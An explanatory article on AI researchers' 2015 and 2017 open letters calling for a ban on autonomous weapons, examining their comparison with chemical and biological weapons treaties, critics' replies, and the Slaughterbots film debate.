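# AI researchers' open letters likening autonomous weapons to chemical and biological weapons

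## The 2015 open letter and what it compared

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. One example is a small armed quadcopter that searches a town for people who fit a description and kills them. Cruise missiles and remotely piloted drones do not count as long as people make all the targeting decisions. These examples come from an open letter that AI and robotics researchers published in July 2015, asking for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from new technology, hosts the text as *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015). The researchers compared themselves to chemists and biologists, most of whom, they wrote, have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons.

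The comparison draws on two treaties. The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 bans biological weapons but has no inspection system. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) of 1993 bans chemical weapons, provides for inspections and requires the chemical industry to report its activities. The researchers hoped to influence talks under a different treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose protocols restrict particular weapons such as landmines and blinding lasers. The CCW has 128 member states, according to Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). They have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 and decide by consensus, so a few determined states can hold up the rest.

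### From an email to an open letter

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the leading AI textbook, became involved in the subject in February 2013, when Human Rights Watch emailed him to ask for his support for a new campaign against "killer robots". He recalled in *Banning Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that the organization raised the possibility of robots accidentally targeting children with toy guns and warned that machines would lack human compassion. In his first reply, he suggested a professional code for computer scientists, with a rule along the lines of "Do not design algorithms that can decide to kill humans."

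In April 2015 he spoke to a CCW meeting of experts in Geneva. He explained autonomy using chess programs. People write the program and press "start", and it then picks its moves in positions nobody has seen before. He also tried to correct the timetable for autonomous weapons. Arms control groups had been talking about 20 to 30 years, while his colleagues in robotics said "18 months, tops".

Russell doubted that appeals to morality and honour would sway the governments that mattered, so in his talk he appealed to their self-interest. He argued that an arms race would end in small, cheap weapons that one person could launch by the million. He classed these as weapons of mass destruction, a label still in dispute. The ambassadors of Cuba, Pakistan and Venezuela liked the talk, but the Americans and British did not.

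Wareham (2015), coordinator of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, writes in *Report on Activities* that someone at the same session asked Russell where the AI community stood on these weapons. According to an eyewitness report in The New Atlantis (2015), Russell urged his colleagues to repudiate the push to build them and said that major professional organisations had begun to do so. The open letter followed three months later. It was Russell's idea, according to an NPR report carried by GBH (2015). Russell and Toby Walsh, an AI professor at the University of New South Wales, announced it on 28 July 2015 at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence (IJCAI) in Buenos Aires. FLI, co-founded by the physicist Max Tegmark, helped organise the letter and managed the signatures.

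### The argument of the text

The four-paragraph letter starts with feasibility. The signatories wrote that deployment was possible in practice, if not in law, "within years, not decades". Ricardo Rodriguez, an AI researcher at the University of Buenos Aires, disagreed, telling the news agency AFP for *No sci-fi joke* (2015) that "we are far from making killer military robots".

Two French computer scientists and an American philosopher, Ganascia, Tessier and Powers (2018), objected more fully in *On the Autonomy and Threat of "Killer Robots"*. They pointed out that existing weapons recognise large objects such as radars and tanks by matching sensor signals against a library of signatures, and cannot tell whether civilians are nearby. Recognising a fighter who wears no uniform is far harder, and they thought it impossible to assemble the data to train a machine to do it.

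Russell argued that a weapon does not need to be that good. He wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that a weapon that works 80% of the time is adequate by military standards, whereas a self-driving car must not make mistakes. He also cited a 2021 UN report on the use of Turkish Kargu drones in Libya as evidence that such weapons already existed. The disagreement is partly about what counts as working. A machine that obeys the laws of war is much harder to build than one that kills people who roughly fit a description, and a warlord intent on ethnic cleansing would settle for the cruder machine.

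The signatories then gave one sentence to the usual arguments for and against autonomous weapons, which were that they reduce casualties for the side that owns them but lower the threshold for going to war. The key question, they wrote, was whether to start a global AI arms race or prevent one. They argued that if any major military power pushed ahead, a race was "virtually inevitable" and would make autonomous weapons "the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow", because the weapons need no costly or rare materials and any significant military power could mass-produce them. They expected the weapons to then reach the black market and, through it, terrorists, dictators and warlords.

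The 2015 letter does not repeat the 2013 email's points about toy guns and missing compassion. Russell came to see the emphasis on accidental targeting as a strategic mistake because it drew attention away from how the weapons would change war. It also let the American and British delegations argue that automated targeting would be more precise and so protect civilians. Russell objected that they were assuming armies would use autonomous weapons much as they use drones. If more parties used autonomous weapons, more often and against other targets, civilian deaths could rise however accurate each weapon was.

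Ganascia and colleagues found the arms-race argument inconsistent. They reasoned that if only major powers can afford to develop the weapons, the weapons will not quickly become cheap enough for everyone, since nuclear weapons set off an arms race but remained limited to a few countries. They weakened this point, though, by granting that some weapons might be easy to copy once the information technology exists, and that civilian industry now leads the military in that technology. The letter's argument is consistent if major powers contribute mass production and most of the invention has already been done elsewhere. The signatories did not say this explicitly, and not all of them shared the fear of small actors. Mark Gubrud, who signed, told Communications of the ACM (2015) that the real danger lay in the superpowers' stockpiles.

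The letter closes with a request for "a ban on offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control", which leaves much open to interpretation. Meaningful human control roughly means that a person exercises enough judgement over an attack to be the one deciding it. At the April meeting, two-thirds of the states in the opening debate referred to it or something similar, by Wareham's count, but France found it "too vague" and the United States spoke of "appropriate levels of human judgment". Russell told the delegates that inspectors should be able to tell from a weapon's hardware or software whether it allowed such control. But Ryan Gariepy, a robotics entrepreneur who also wanted a ban, said in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 article *Industry Urges United Nations to Ban Lethal Autonomous Weapons in New Open Letter* that he knew of no feature that both makes a weapon fully autonomous and is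 easy for an outsider to audit.

The letter's term "offensive" is no clearer. Russell told Communications of the ACM that nobody was discussing a ban on smart anti-missile missiles, since they don't kill anyone. But in the interview that GBH carried, he also described sentry robots in Korea's Demilitarized Zone that can track a person two miles away and be switched to shoot without approval. He called the idea of robots tracking and killing people "repulsive". A sentry gun both guards a border and kills people, and the letter gives no way to tell which of those facts determines whether it counts as offensive.

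Ganascia and colleagues traced the definition to a 2012 US Department of Defense directive, which also counts a weapon as autonomous if a human supervises it and can override it. The signatories left that part out. Walsh told Communications of the ACM that they had been imprecise on purpose, to leave diplomats room to bargain. That is a reasonable way to open a negotiation, but it let thousands of people endorse a ban without having to agree on which weapons it would cover.

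### The claims inside the comparison

The comparison takes up two sentences of the letter, and they contain several claims that need different kinds of evidence.

The signatories wrote that most chemists and biologists have no interest in building chemical or biological weapons, and that "most AI researchers have no interest in building AI weapons". A survey could test this, but they cited none. The word "most" matters because a weapons programme needs only a willing minority. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots dropped it when summarising the letter in *Artificial intelligence experts call for ban* (2015), and wrote that scientists had no interest in chemical or biological weapons and "therefore" supported the treaties. The signatories had not drawn that causal link.

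The letter also claims that researchers who build AI weapons may "tarnish their field" and provoke a public backlash that deprives society of the benefits of AI. This gives researchers who might otherwise have been content to abstain a reason to care what their colleagues do, and so to want a general ban. The comparison with chemists and biologists does little to support this prediction, because the letter gives no case in which chemistry or biology suffered such a backlash.

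Lastly, the signatories wrote that chemists and biologists "have broadly supported international agreements that have successfully prohibited chemical and ...". The claim that scientists supported the agreements is again about their conduct, and Ganascia and colleagues dispute the history behind it. Only the claim that the agreements succeeded is relevant to whether a ban on autonomous weapons could work. Even that inference assumes, though the signatories do not say so, that autonomous weapons resemble chemical and biological ones in whatever made those bans hold.

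The signatories added that most physicists supported the treaties banning space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers. Walsh relied on the laser example in an article for The Conversation on the day of the letter's launch. The protocol banning blinding lasers came into force in 1998, and the International Committee of the Red Cross called it the first ban since 1868 on a weapon that had not yet reached the battlefield. The ban the researchers wanted in 2015 was closer to this than to a ban on weapons that armies had already used.

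Walsh also made fairly modest claims for a ban. Lasers that could blind still exist, since eye surgeons use the same technology, and Walsh thought a few lines of code could turn an autonomous car into a weapon. He expected a ban to work through stigma and the market. Regular armies would probably hold back, and terrorists would have to build their own weapons because nobody would sell them any. But if a few lines of code can convert a civilian machine, having to build their own weapons would not be much of an obstacle for terrorists. Walsh's argument is stronger for armies, which need weapons in quantity and have more to lose from being caught.

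In making the comparison, the signatories did not promise to refrain from building autonomous weapons themselves. A pledge not to take part came only in 2018. Russell told Communications of the ACM that someone could in theory work on AI weapons, for instance to defend their country against an unprovoked attack, and still consistently argue for a ban. The rule he had suggested to Human Rights Watch in 2013 would have forbidden at least some of that work.

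### Who signed, and how many

Reported signature counts vary widely. On launch day, Walsh wrote of more than 1,000 leading researchers, while an Associated Press story in R&D World (2015) gave 700 researchers and more than 600 other experts. A day later the total had passed 12,000, according to *Open letter on AI weapons* (Tegmark, 2015). The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots (2015) later circulated a copy of the letter with a count of 20,171.

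| Date of count | AI and robotics researchers | Others | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 July 2015 | 700 | more than 600 | R&D World |
| 29 July 2015 | over 1,700 | over 11,000 | Tegmark |
| Undated, before mid-January 2016 | 2,981 | 17,190 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 15 January 2016 | 3,037 | more than 17,000 | Campaign to Stop Killer Robots |
| 2018 | more than 3,700 | more than 20,000 | Ganascia and colleagues |
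| 2022 | 4,667 | nearly 27,000 | Issues in Science and Technology |
| 2026 | 34,378 in all | | Future of Life Institute |

Reported signatory counts differ mostly because they were taken on different dates, and the list stayed open for years. They also differ because some press reports counted other endorsers as AI researchers. An early copy of the list in Portside's *Autonomous Weapons* (2015) has Demis Hassabis, Yann LeCun and Geoffrey Hinton under researchers, but Elon Musk, Stephen Hawking and Tegmark under "other endorsers". Some press reports included Musk and Hawking among the researchers. In the signatories list of the *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2016), FLI says it verified names through email checks, filters for spam and duplicates, and a review by its staff.

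These figures cannot show what most AI researchers want, because nobody compared them with the size of the field, and people who disagreed had no list to sign. They are better evidence of what the field's leaders want, since the researchers who signed included at least 14 current and past presidents of AI and robotics organisations. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed along with 21 of the lab's engineers, developers and scientists, according to the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. Musk, who ran SpaceX and Tesla, urged the public on Twitter to sign.

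### The founders' letter of 2017

Walsh helped to organise another letter two years later, this time from company founders. He released it at the IJCAI conference in Melbourne in August 2017 with the signatures of 116 founders of robotics and AI firms from 26 countries, among them Musk, Hassabis and DeepMind's Mustafa Suleyman. *An Open Letter to the United Nations Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons* (2017) does not mention chemical or biological weapons or use the word "ban". The founders implored the CCW's members to "find a way to protect us all from these dangers", and regretted that the first meeting of a new expert group had been cancelled because some states had not paid their dues. Fortune (2017) noted that the accompanying press release, *Killer robots* (2017), was bolder. In it, Walsh called for a ban "similar to bans on chemical and other weapons", and the deep-learning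 researcher Yoshua Bengio wanted the international community to treat the matter as it had treated biological, chemical and nuclear weapons. Walsh repeated the parallel to IEEE Spectrum, adding blinding lasers and anti-personnel mines. By then the comparison was only with the treaties, and no longer with the chemists and biologists who wanted no part in such weapons.

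## Does the history of chemical and biological weapons support the comparison?

Critics began replying to the letter within days. Most doubted that a ban could keep armies from using such a useful technology, or thought that it shouldn't, and they said little about chemists and biologists. The signatories often replied by pointing to the chemical and biological weapons treaties, so much of their case depends on how well those treaties have worked.

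### The critics of 2015

Evan Ackerman, a technology journalist, argued that nobody could prevent armed autonomous robots from existing, so people should work on making them ethical. Gizmodo's *Why the Argument Against a Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Falls Flat* (2015) quotes him at length. He thought a robot with existing sensors could apply a soldier's rules of engagement by checking whether a target has a weapon, is pointing it or has fired it. Comparing armed robots to self-driving cars, he argued that if a car is even 5% more likely than its owner to keep the owner safe, the owner should let it drive, and that if armed robots could reduce casualties, people might be obliged to develop them.

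The Gizmodo writer, who had signed the letter, answered that Ackerman had considered only robots that stay within their ethical programming. The proposed ban targeted weapons beyond meaningful human control. If, as Ackerman argued, no treaty can stop a dictator from acquiring armed robots, it is also hard to see what would make the dictator install the ethical software.

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at Georgia Tech, made the case about casualties more carefully in *Warfighting Robots Could Reduce Civilian Casualties* (IEEE Spectrum, 2015). Soldiers commit war crimes for reasons that include revenge, frustration and poor training. A robot doesn't need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire when it is unsure of a target. It could also report abuses by the soldiers around it. If robots came to obey the laws of war better than people do, Arkin thought there might be a moral duty to use them.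 He expected this to take a long time, and he did not oppose a ban in principle. He told campaigners it would be better to ask for a moratorium, though he found even that hard to imagine.

Ganascia and colleagues also criticized the letter, but they did not share Arkin's confidence in robots. The laws of war require soldiers to distinguish fighters from civilians and to keep their attacks proportionate. In 2018 they saw no obvious way to turn either principle into criteria for a machine, and they noted that the signatories had missed this argument, which would have helped their case. They also thought the call for a ban came late, because they read the Pentagon's 2012 directive as a ten-year moratorium. They seem to have misread the directive, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force but does not ban autonomous weapons.

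Jai Galliott, a robotics researcher who had once supported the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, was harsher. In *Why we should welcome 'killer robots', not ban them* (Galliott, 2015), he called the letter "misguided and perhaps even reckless". He argued that no robot kills without human intervention, since people program it and a commander decides to use it. He said navies already had automatic guns that shoot down incoming missiles, and nobody objected to them because they operate far out at sea. He suspected that many signatories were really afraid of sentient robots. He also thought UN bans were almost useless, citing people who had lost legs to recently laid landmines.

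Walsh answered him point by point in The Conversation. He wrote that the South Korean sentry robots can already kill without human approval, that the naval guns are defensive and so the proposed ban would not cover them, and that the letter did not mention sentience. He said the UN bans on biological weapons, space-based nuclear weapons and blinding lasers had been very successful. Some states had broken or never ratified the bans on chemical weapons, landmines and cluster munitions, but he argued that stigma had still limited the use of these weapons. He added that states had destroyed 46 million landmines since the landmine ban.

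Galliott and Walsh meant different things by human intervention. Galliott counted the involvement of the programmer and the commander, and by that standard even a landmine is under human control. For Walsh, a weapon acts without human intervention if nobody chooses the particular target. They were both right about landmines, since a ban can lead to the removal of millions of mines while people still lose legs to new ones.

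The last exchange came in October, when Sam Wallace, a former US Army officer, called the proposed ban "unrealistic and dangerous". He argued that it would harm American security and that game theory counted against it. Tegmark (2015), in *Wallace defends AI weapons*, announced a reply written with Russell and Walsh. The three replied that Wallace's objections about realism and security would apply to any arms treaty. They wrote that treaties had curbed chemical weapons even though these are easier to make than autonomous ones. They also pointed out that the ban would cover only offensive weapons, so a country could still automate its defences.

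The usual game-theoretic objection to arms control is the prisoner's dilemma. Each state does better by arming, whatever its rivals do, so they all arm, even though all would prefer that none did. A treaty can solve this only if it makes cheating less attractive, for instance through inspections, punishment or a loss of trust. Whether the chemical and biological treaties have done that is a historical question.

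### How chemists and biologists behaved

The signatories' claim that most scientists don't want to build weapons fits the early history of chemical weapons badly. Ganascia and colleagues pointed out that German and French chemists developed many of the gases of the First World War, including phosgene and mustard gas. Fritz Haber, who organised the German chlorine attack at Ypres in April 1915, won a Nobel Prize in chemistry. In the United States, the government had 118 chemists working on gas within two months of entering the war. Lee Lewis, until then better known for work on making swimming pools cleaner, gave his name to the blister agent lewisite. Robert Williams studied the poison ricin and later synthesised vitamin B1. These people had shown no particular interest in weapons before the war, and they built them because their countries were fighting. The signatories' claim may well be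 true in peacetime, but it is a poor guide to what scientists will do in a war.

American chemists also fought the first major treaty, the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which bans using chemical and bacteriological weapons in war but not possessing them. The council of the American Chemical Society declared its opposition on 3 August 1925, less than two months after countries signed the protocol. The society lobbied every senator, arguing that gas was effective and more humane than the alternatives. People who took this view often cited British army figures, since disputed, in which 3% of gas casualties died, compared with 40% of casualties from other weapons.

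Arkin's argument for robots has much the same form. It could still be right, because a robot might learn to tell soldiers from civilians, which gas cannot do. But the similarity is a reason to ask who is making the argument and what they stand to gain. At least 500 of the society's members had served in the army's Chemical Warfare Service, which was trying to avoid being abolished after the war.

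The State Department withdrew the Geneva Protocol from the Senate in December 1926 without a vote, and the United States did not ratify it until 1975. Opposition from chemists was only part of the reason. Veterans' groups also opposed it, and an 18-month delay by the government and the Senate gave opponents time to organise.

The society changed its position in September 1970, as Price (1974), a former president of the society, reminded a senator. Its resolution endorsed President Nixon's recent decision to send the protocol back to the Senate, so the chemists were following the government. In 1973 they went further than the government by asking for ratification without the exceptions Nixon wanted for tear gas and herbicides.

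The best evidence for the AI letters' signatories comes from the 1960s. Russell wrote in *Issues in Science and Technology* that American biologists and chemists warned President Johnson in 1966 that biological weapons would become cheap weapons of mass extermination, and that Nixon later became convinced such weapons would reduce American security. The scientists began collecting signatures for a petition in September 1966. More than 5,000 people, including 17 Nobel Prize winners, had signed by the time it was delivered in February 1967, according to the scientists' press release, *U.S. Scientists Ask Review of Chemical and Biological Weapons Policy* (1967).

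The scientists who appealed to President Johnson warned that chemical and biological weapons could become far cheaper than nuclear ones, but they asked for less than Russell's account might suggest. They wanted a White House study, an end to the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam, and a promise that the United States would not use chemical or biological weapons first. They did not ask it to give up the weapons it had. Kramer's *Over 5000 Scientists Ask President To Ban Chemical-Biological Warfare*, whose headline overstated their request, reported that four of them spent an hour and a half with Johnson's science adviser and an arms control official.

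One of the four, the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, probably had more influence on his own than the petition did. In 1963 he had visited Fort Detrick, the army's biological weapons laboratory, where a colonel told him that it made anthrax spores because they would be cheaper than nuclear weapons. Meselson recalls in Statecraft's *How to Ban Biological Weapons* that he soon saw this as a reason to stop, because the United States benefits when strategic weapons are too expensive for almost anyone else, and it was paying to invent one that anybody could have. Russell made nearly the same argument about small drones to the diplomats in Geneva.

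Meselson had access to the president that most scientists lack. His friend Henry Kissinger, who had an office next door to his laboratory, became Nixon's national security adviser. Nixon renounced biological weapons in November 1969 and extended the renunciation to toxins three months later. By Meselson's account, Kissinger told him that the only part of his paper on toxins that had mattered to Nixon was about the president's credibility. Meselson had taken the key words of that part from a newspaper editorial.

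Tucker and Mahan (2009), in *President Nixon's Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program*, attribute the decision to a mixture of international, domestic, bureaucratic and personal factors. Scientists supplied an argument that the government eventually accepted, which is a precedent for the 2015 letter. However, a few thousand signatures can't show whether most biologists and chemists in 1967, or most AI researchers, shared the signatories' views.

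The Soviet Union is a much worse case for the letters' signatories. It signed the BWC in 1972 but then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. The programme employed thousands of scientists and technicians, and the state had no trouble finding biologists for it. President Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme had continued despite the treaty.

### What the treaties achieved

Russell told Crowder (2017), in an interview for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, that the CWC works because it stops mass production, even though recipes for nearly all chemical weapons are on the web. If someone orders 500 tons of a chemical that could go into a weapon, the company has to find out who they are before shipping it. He wanted drone manufacturers to check their customers too, and to report large orders. He saw it as a big weakness of the BWC that it has no verification and does not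 require industry to cooperate.

The two treaties differ in this way partly because of how industry behaved. According to Meselson, chemical companies supported the CWC because *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides, had damaged chemistry's reputation. Monsanto and DuPont each lent staff to help design the inspections, while making sure the treaty would not hurt their business.

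Drug companies never played that part in the talks on inspections for the BWC. Meselson says their trade association assumed factory visits would be bad for them. When he asked Roy Vagelos, the head of Merck, Vagelos said he would welcome verification, because drug companies keep their secrets mostly in research laboratories rather than factories. By then the United States had already left the negotiations. If Meselson is right, the BWC lacks inspections partly because nobody asked executives like Vagelos in time.

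He still thinks a treaty without inspections is worth having, for a reason he learned from a Soviet negotiator of the CWC. Governments usually decide on a weapons programme in committee, and a treaty lets someone from the foreign ministry ask what will happen if the other side finds out. Leaders caught lying to each other find it hard to negotiate afterwards. This partly answers Wallace's point about game theory, because the risk of exposure makes cheating less attractive even without inspectors. But the Soviet government ran its secret programme despite knowing that risk.

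The record on chemical weapons is better, but it still includes repeated attacks. Iraq used gas against Iran in the 1980s despite the Geneva Protocol. In August 2013 a sarin attack near Damascus killed 1,429 people by the US government's count, 426 of them children. Syria joined the CWC within weeks, under threat of American air strikes, and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical weapons for destruction. Attacks with chlorine and sarin continued after it joined.

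Russell told Crowder that the international community comes down "extremely hard" on a country like Syria, which overstates the response. The United States bombed a Syrian air base in 2017, but the other members of the Chemical Weapons Convention did not suspend Syria's voting rights until 2021. His narrower claim is better supported. The large declared stockpiles are gone, and the United States finished destroying its own in 2023. What remains is mostly small-scale use and any stockpiles that states have hidden. The 2015 letter's phrase "successfully prohibited" is too strong for chemical weapons, and for biological weapons it leaves out the largest known violation.

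### Where autonomous weapons differ

Military usefulness may be the most important difference between autonomous weapons and chemical and biological weapons. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapon Systems Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*, a 2024 position paper for the machine learning conference ICML, Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues argued that the weapons that states ban tend to be both inhumane and not very effective. They would have preferred that nobody ever develop "killer robots", but thought that too many already existed and that they were too useful for states to agree to a ban, so they proposed limits on use and on the degree of autonomy instead. Paul Scharre and Megan Lamberth argued in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022) that the success of arms control depends partly on how a weapon's military value compares with how horrible people find it.

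Biological weapons fit this pattern. Meselson says that Fort Detrick had great trouble interesting any of the armed services in its products. A commander needs to know how many aircraft to send, which depends on the dose that infects a person, and for most diseases nobody knew that dose. Researchers found the dose for tularemia, or rabbit fever, by infecting hundreds of Seventh-day Adventist volunteers and then treating them. As far as Meselson knows, the Air Force still didn't buy the tularemia weapon.

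Gas also fits the pattern of countries giving up weapons they don't find useful, though less neatly. By the end of the First World War, about a third of the shells that American artillery fired in France contained gas, and the Senate would not give it up while many Americans still thought it useful. Landmines are the best counterexample, since they are useful and most countries have joined a treaty banning them. But the United States, Russia and China never joined, and in 2025 Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice that they were leaving the treaty because of the threat from Russia.

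The next difficulty is limiting supply. Russell argued in 2017 that anyone who wants only a few dozen armed drones may as well have people fly them, and that autonomy becomes necessary only for attacks with tens of thousands. A treaty that prevented mass production would then stop the attacks he feared most, even if hobbyists could still build a few weapons. The argument is good, but the war in Ukraine has weakened it, because jamming cuts the link between pilot and drone and so now gives an army a reason to automate even a single drone.

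It is also unclear what the equivalent of the 500 tons of chemicals would be for autonomous weapons. Simmons-Edler and colleagues point out that these weapons run on small embedded processors, need neither large models nor data centres, and are fielded in large numbers by Russia despite heavy sanctions. Patrick Lin, a philosopher at California Polytechnic State University who sympathised with the ban, told Gizmodo that it is "a short hop from innocent research to weaponization". Many ordinary chemicals can also be used in weapons, but the amount needed for a weapon is bulky, while software can be copied for free. Explosives and finished aircraft may be better targets for control.

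Inspectors would also have a harder job with autonomous weapons. They can test a chemical sample, but the difference between a legal autonomous weapon and an illegal one might be a setting. The Korean sentry robot has an automatic mode, and the naval guns that Galliott described can run under either computer or manual control. An inspector who found such a weapon in manual mode could infer little about how its owner would use it in a war.

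The people who worked on the earlier bans also struggled with where to draw the line. Toxins are poisons made by living things, but chemists can often synthesise them, so Nixon's officials disagreed about whether to renounce them along with germs. The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to keep all toxins. Kissinger proposed keeping only synthetic ones, although they would have been hard to tell from natural ones on a battlefield. Nixon renounced them all. Russell thinks this kind of simple rule is part of why the chemical and biological bans have been effective. In war, they forbid even irritants that many countries allow their police to use.

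Popular Science's *A Ban on Autonomous Killer Robots Is Inevitable* (2015) asked what would have happened if the world had banned chemical weapons before the first gas clouds. The main European powers had tried in 1899, when they agreed not to use projectiles whose sole purpose was to spread asphyxiating gas. This narrow ban failed badly in 1915, when the Germans released chlorine from cylinders at Ypres and could say that they had fired no projectiles.

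The word "offensive" in the 2015 letter allows the same kind of evasion. Popular Science imagined a swarm that attacks only other drones. Such a swarm would explode among civilians if it found enemy drones in a crowd, even though it sounds as defensive as a naval gun.

A limit on size would be easier to measure. In late 2019 Tegmark invited supporters and opponents of autonomous weapons to his house, where they discussed banning those below a certain weight and explosive payload. The St Petersburg Declaration of 1868 set a precedent by banning exploding projectiles under 400 grams, and that ban still roughly holds. The proposed limit would have let major powers keep their autonomous submarines and fighter aircraft. Russell thought such a deal better than nothing, but he expected manufacturers to keep pushing for smaller weapons, and he disliked the implication that machines are allowed to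 decide whom to kill.

### Blinding lasers and Kalashnikovs

Blinding lasers are a closer precedent than chemical or biological weapons, and the ban on them seems to have held. Walsh noted in his reply to Galliott that China and the United States had both developed such lasers before the ban took effect, and in 2015 he knew of no battlefield where anyone was using them. However, armies gave up little under the ban, because it covers only lasers designed to blind people permanently and leaves armies free to use others for finding ranges, guiding bombs and damaging equipment. They would have to give up far more under a ban on autonomous weapons.

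The signatories' comparison with Kalashnikovs works against their comparison with chemical and biological weapons, because no treaty bans Kalashnikovs. They meant it as a prediction of what would happen without a ban, so they were not contradicting themselves. But rifles are everywhere because they are cheap and every army wants them, and a weapon that every army wants is a poor candidate for a ban. Tom Simpson, an Oxford philosopher and former Royal Marine, argued for regulation instead, calling in *Will killer robots be the Kalashnikovs of tomorrow?* for serious efforts on domestic and international arms control. Ganascia and colleagues thought the bow and the musket, which nobody has banned either, were better comparisons because autonomy mainly puts more distance between soldiers and their targets.

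Meselson's argument is the signatories' best reply. The easier autonomous weapons are to obtain, as Kalashnikovs are, the more a major power stands to lose from their spread. However, when Nixon agreed to give up biological weapons, he still had nuclear weapons, and his armed services had never much wanted biological ones.

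## The Slaughterbots film and the dispute over drones as weapons of mass destruction

*Slaughterbots*, a film of just under eight minutes, premiered to diplomats at a CCW meeting in Geneva in November 2017. In it, the head of a fictional arms company presents his new product, a palm-sized quadcopter that recognises faces and carries an explosive charge, and it attacks a mannequin on stage. Massacres follow for which nobody claims responsibility, and the victims include members of the US Congress and university students in several countries. Russell appears at the end to say that people can still prevent this.

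The film was Russell's idea. He told Crowder that he and his allies were failing to explain the risk to the public or to officials. At one meeting, a very senior Pentagon official said in earnest that he had consulted his experts and there was no danger of autonomous weapons taking over the world like Skynet, the malevolent computer in the *Terminator* films, which had never been Russell's worry. Russell wrote a one-page outline, little of which survived. The production company came up with the sales pitch, and FLI paid for the film. The quadcopter is entirely computer-generated, but Russell wrote in Issues in Science and Technology that many of his AI colleagues thought the sales pitch was real.

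The film drew more than two million views within weeks (CNAS, *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'*, 2017) and more than 70 million by the end of 2018 (Kallenborn, *Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?*, 2020). Russell was pleased to see stills from it gradually replace pictures of the Terminator in news stories about autonomous weapons. The Russian ambassador in Geneva angrily asked Russell why they were discussing science fiction, when such weapons could not exist for another 25 or 30 years.

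The film also changed the comparison with chemical and biological weapons. In 2015 the signatories compared themselves to chemists and biologists, and their proposed ban to existing treaties. With the film, Russell wanted to show that autonomous weapons become weapons of mass destruction (WMDs) "automatically because you can launch as many as you want". If he is right, small armed drones belong with chemical and biological weapons because of what they can do, whether or not most AI researchers want to build them.

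### Killing without supervision

Each remotely piloted drone needs a pilot, so a large attack needs many trained pilots. Russell argued that autonomy removes this limit, telling Crowder that once a machine can decide to kill, "you can have as much death as you want." He compared this to Google serving a billion customers without a billion employees. Google's software repeats the same operation for each customer, and the company adds capacity by buying more machines.

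With autonomous weapons, a few people could kill as many as a nuclear weapon does, and choose their victims. Russell's examples were all the males between 12 and 60 in a city, or everyone in one ethnic or religious group. The attack would leave the buildings standing. An attacker could also go gradually from ten deaths to a hundred thousand, without crossing an obvious threshold like the first use of a nuclear weapon.

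Two of his figures allow a rough estimate of the death toll. He speculated that a shipping container could hold a million such weapons, and he told Crowder that even 50% reliability would be fine. Assuming that every device that works and gets past the defences kills one person gives an upper limit, since some devices would find nobody and others would target the same person.

| Share that defences stop | Deaths if 1,000,000 are launched | Deaths if 1,000 are launched |
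|---|---|---|
| None | 500,000 | 500 |
| 90% | 50,000 | 50 |
| 99% | 5,000 | 5 |
| 99.9% | 500 | 0 or 1 |

For comparison, Kallenborn puts the deaths from gas in the whole of the First World War at about 90,000.

The death toll depends mostly on who could obtain a million drones and how many would get through, and much less on how reliable the drones are. Raising reliability from 50% to 90% would not even double the deaths, while defences that stopped 99% of the drones instead of 90% would cut them tenfold. The number launched matters as much as the defences. An engineer's assurance that the device would work is therefore little help in estimating how many people would die.

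### Scharre's four objections

Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger, led the Pentagon working group behind the 2012 directive on autonomy in weapons and now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. A month after the premiere he wrote in IEEE Spectrum that the film "works great" as propaganda but "fails miserably" as an argument for a ban. He agreed that the technology existed. His objection, in a passage that Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes, was to four assumptions about how people would behave:

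- Governments will mass-produce lethal microdrones to use as WMDs.
- No effective defences against them exist.
- Governments cannot keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre said these ranged from "questionable, at best, to completely fanciful". But he also thought that nobody could stop terrorists from turning hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, because the technology had already spread too far. This is consistent with his third objection if the crude weapons stay few and the military ones stay under guard. It is also an argument against a ban, which could not prevent the crude weapons. Russell answered that a treaty only has to keep large quantities off the market, as he thought the CWC had done.

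Russell and FLI's Anthony Aguirre, Ariel Conn and Tegmark published a point-by-point reply. Scharre thanked them for it in his closing piece, CNAS's *Debating Slaughterbots and the Future of Autonomous Weapons* (2018), and said he would rather explain the disagreement than prolong it. He wrote that both sides agreed on what was technically feasible but differed over how the technology was likely to develop in practice, which has as much to do with politics and human institutions as with engineering. The calculation above supports him, since its result depends on two numbers that are not really engineering numbers. There is now much more evidence about both numbers.

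### Mass production

In 2017, the year of the film, the Turkish company STM announced the Kargu drone. The current version, the Kargu-2, is the size of a dinner plate and carries about three pounds of explosive. In the Future of Life Institute podcast episode *Stuart Russell and Zachary Kallenborn on Drone Swarms* (2021), Russell said that STM advertised autonomous attacks and face recognition, and that customers could buy as many of the drones as they could afford. He also said that a Russian ambassador had recently said again at the Geneva talks that such weapons were 20 or 30 years away.

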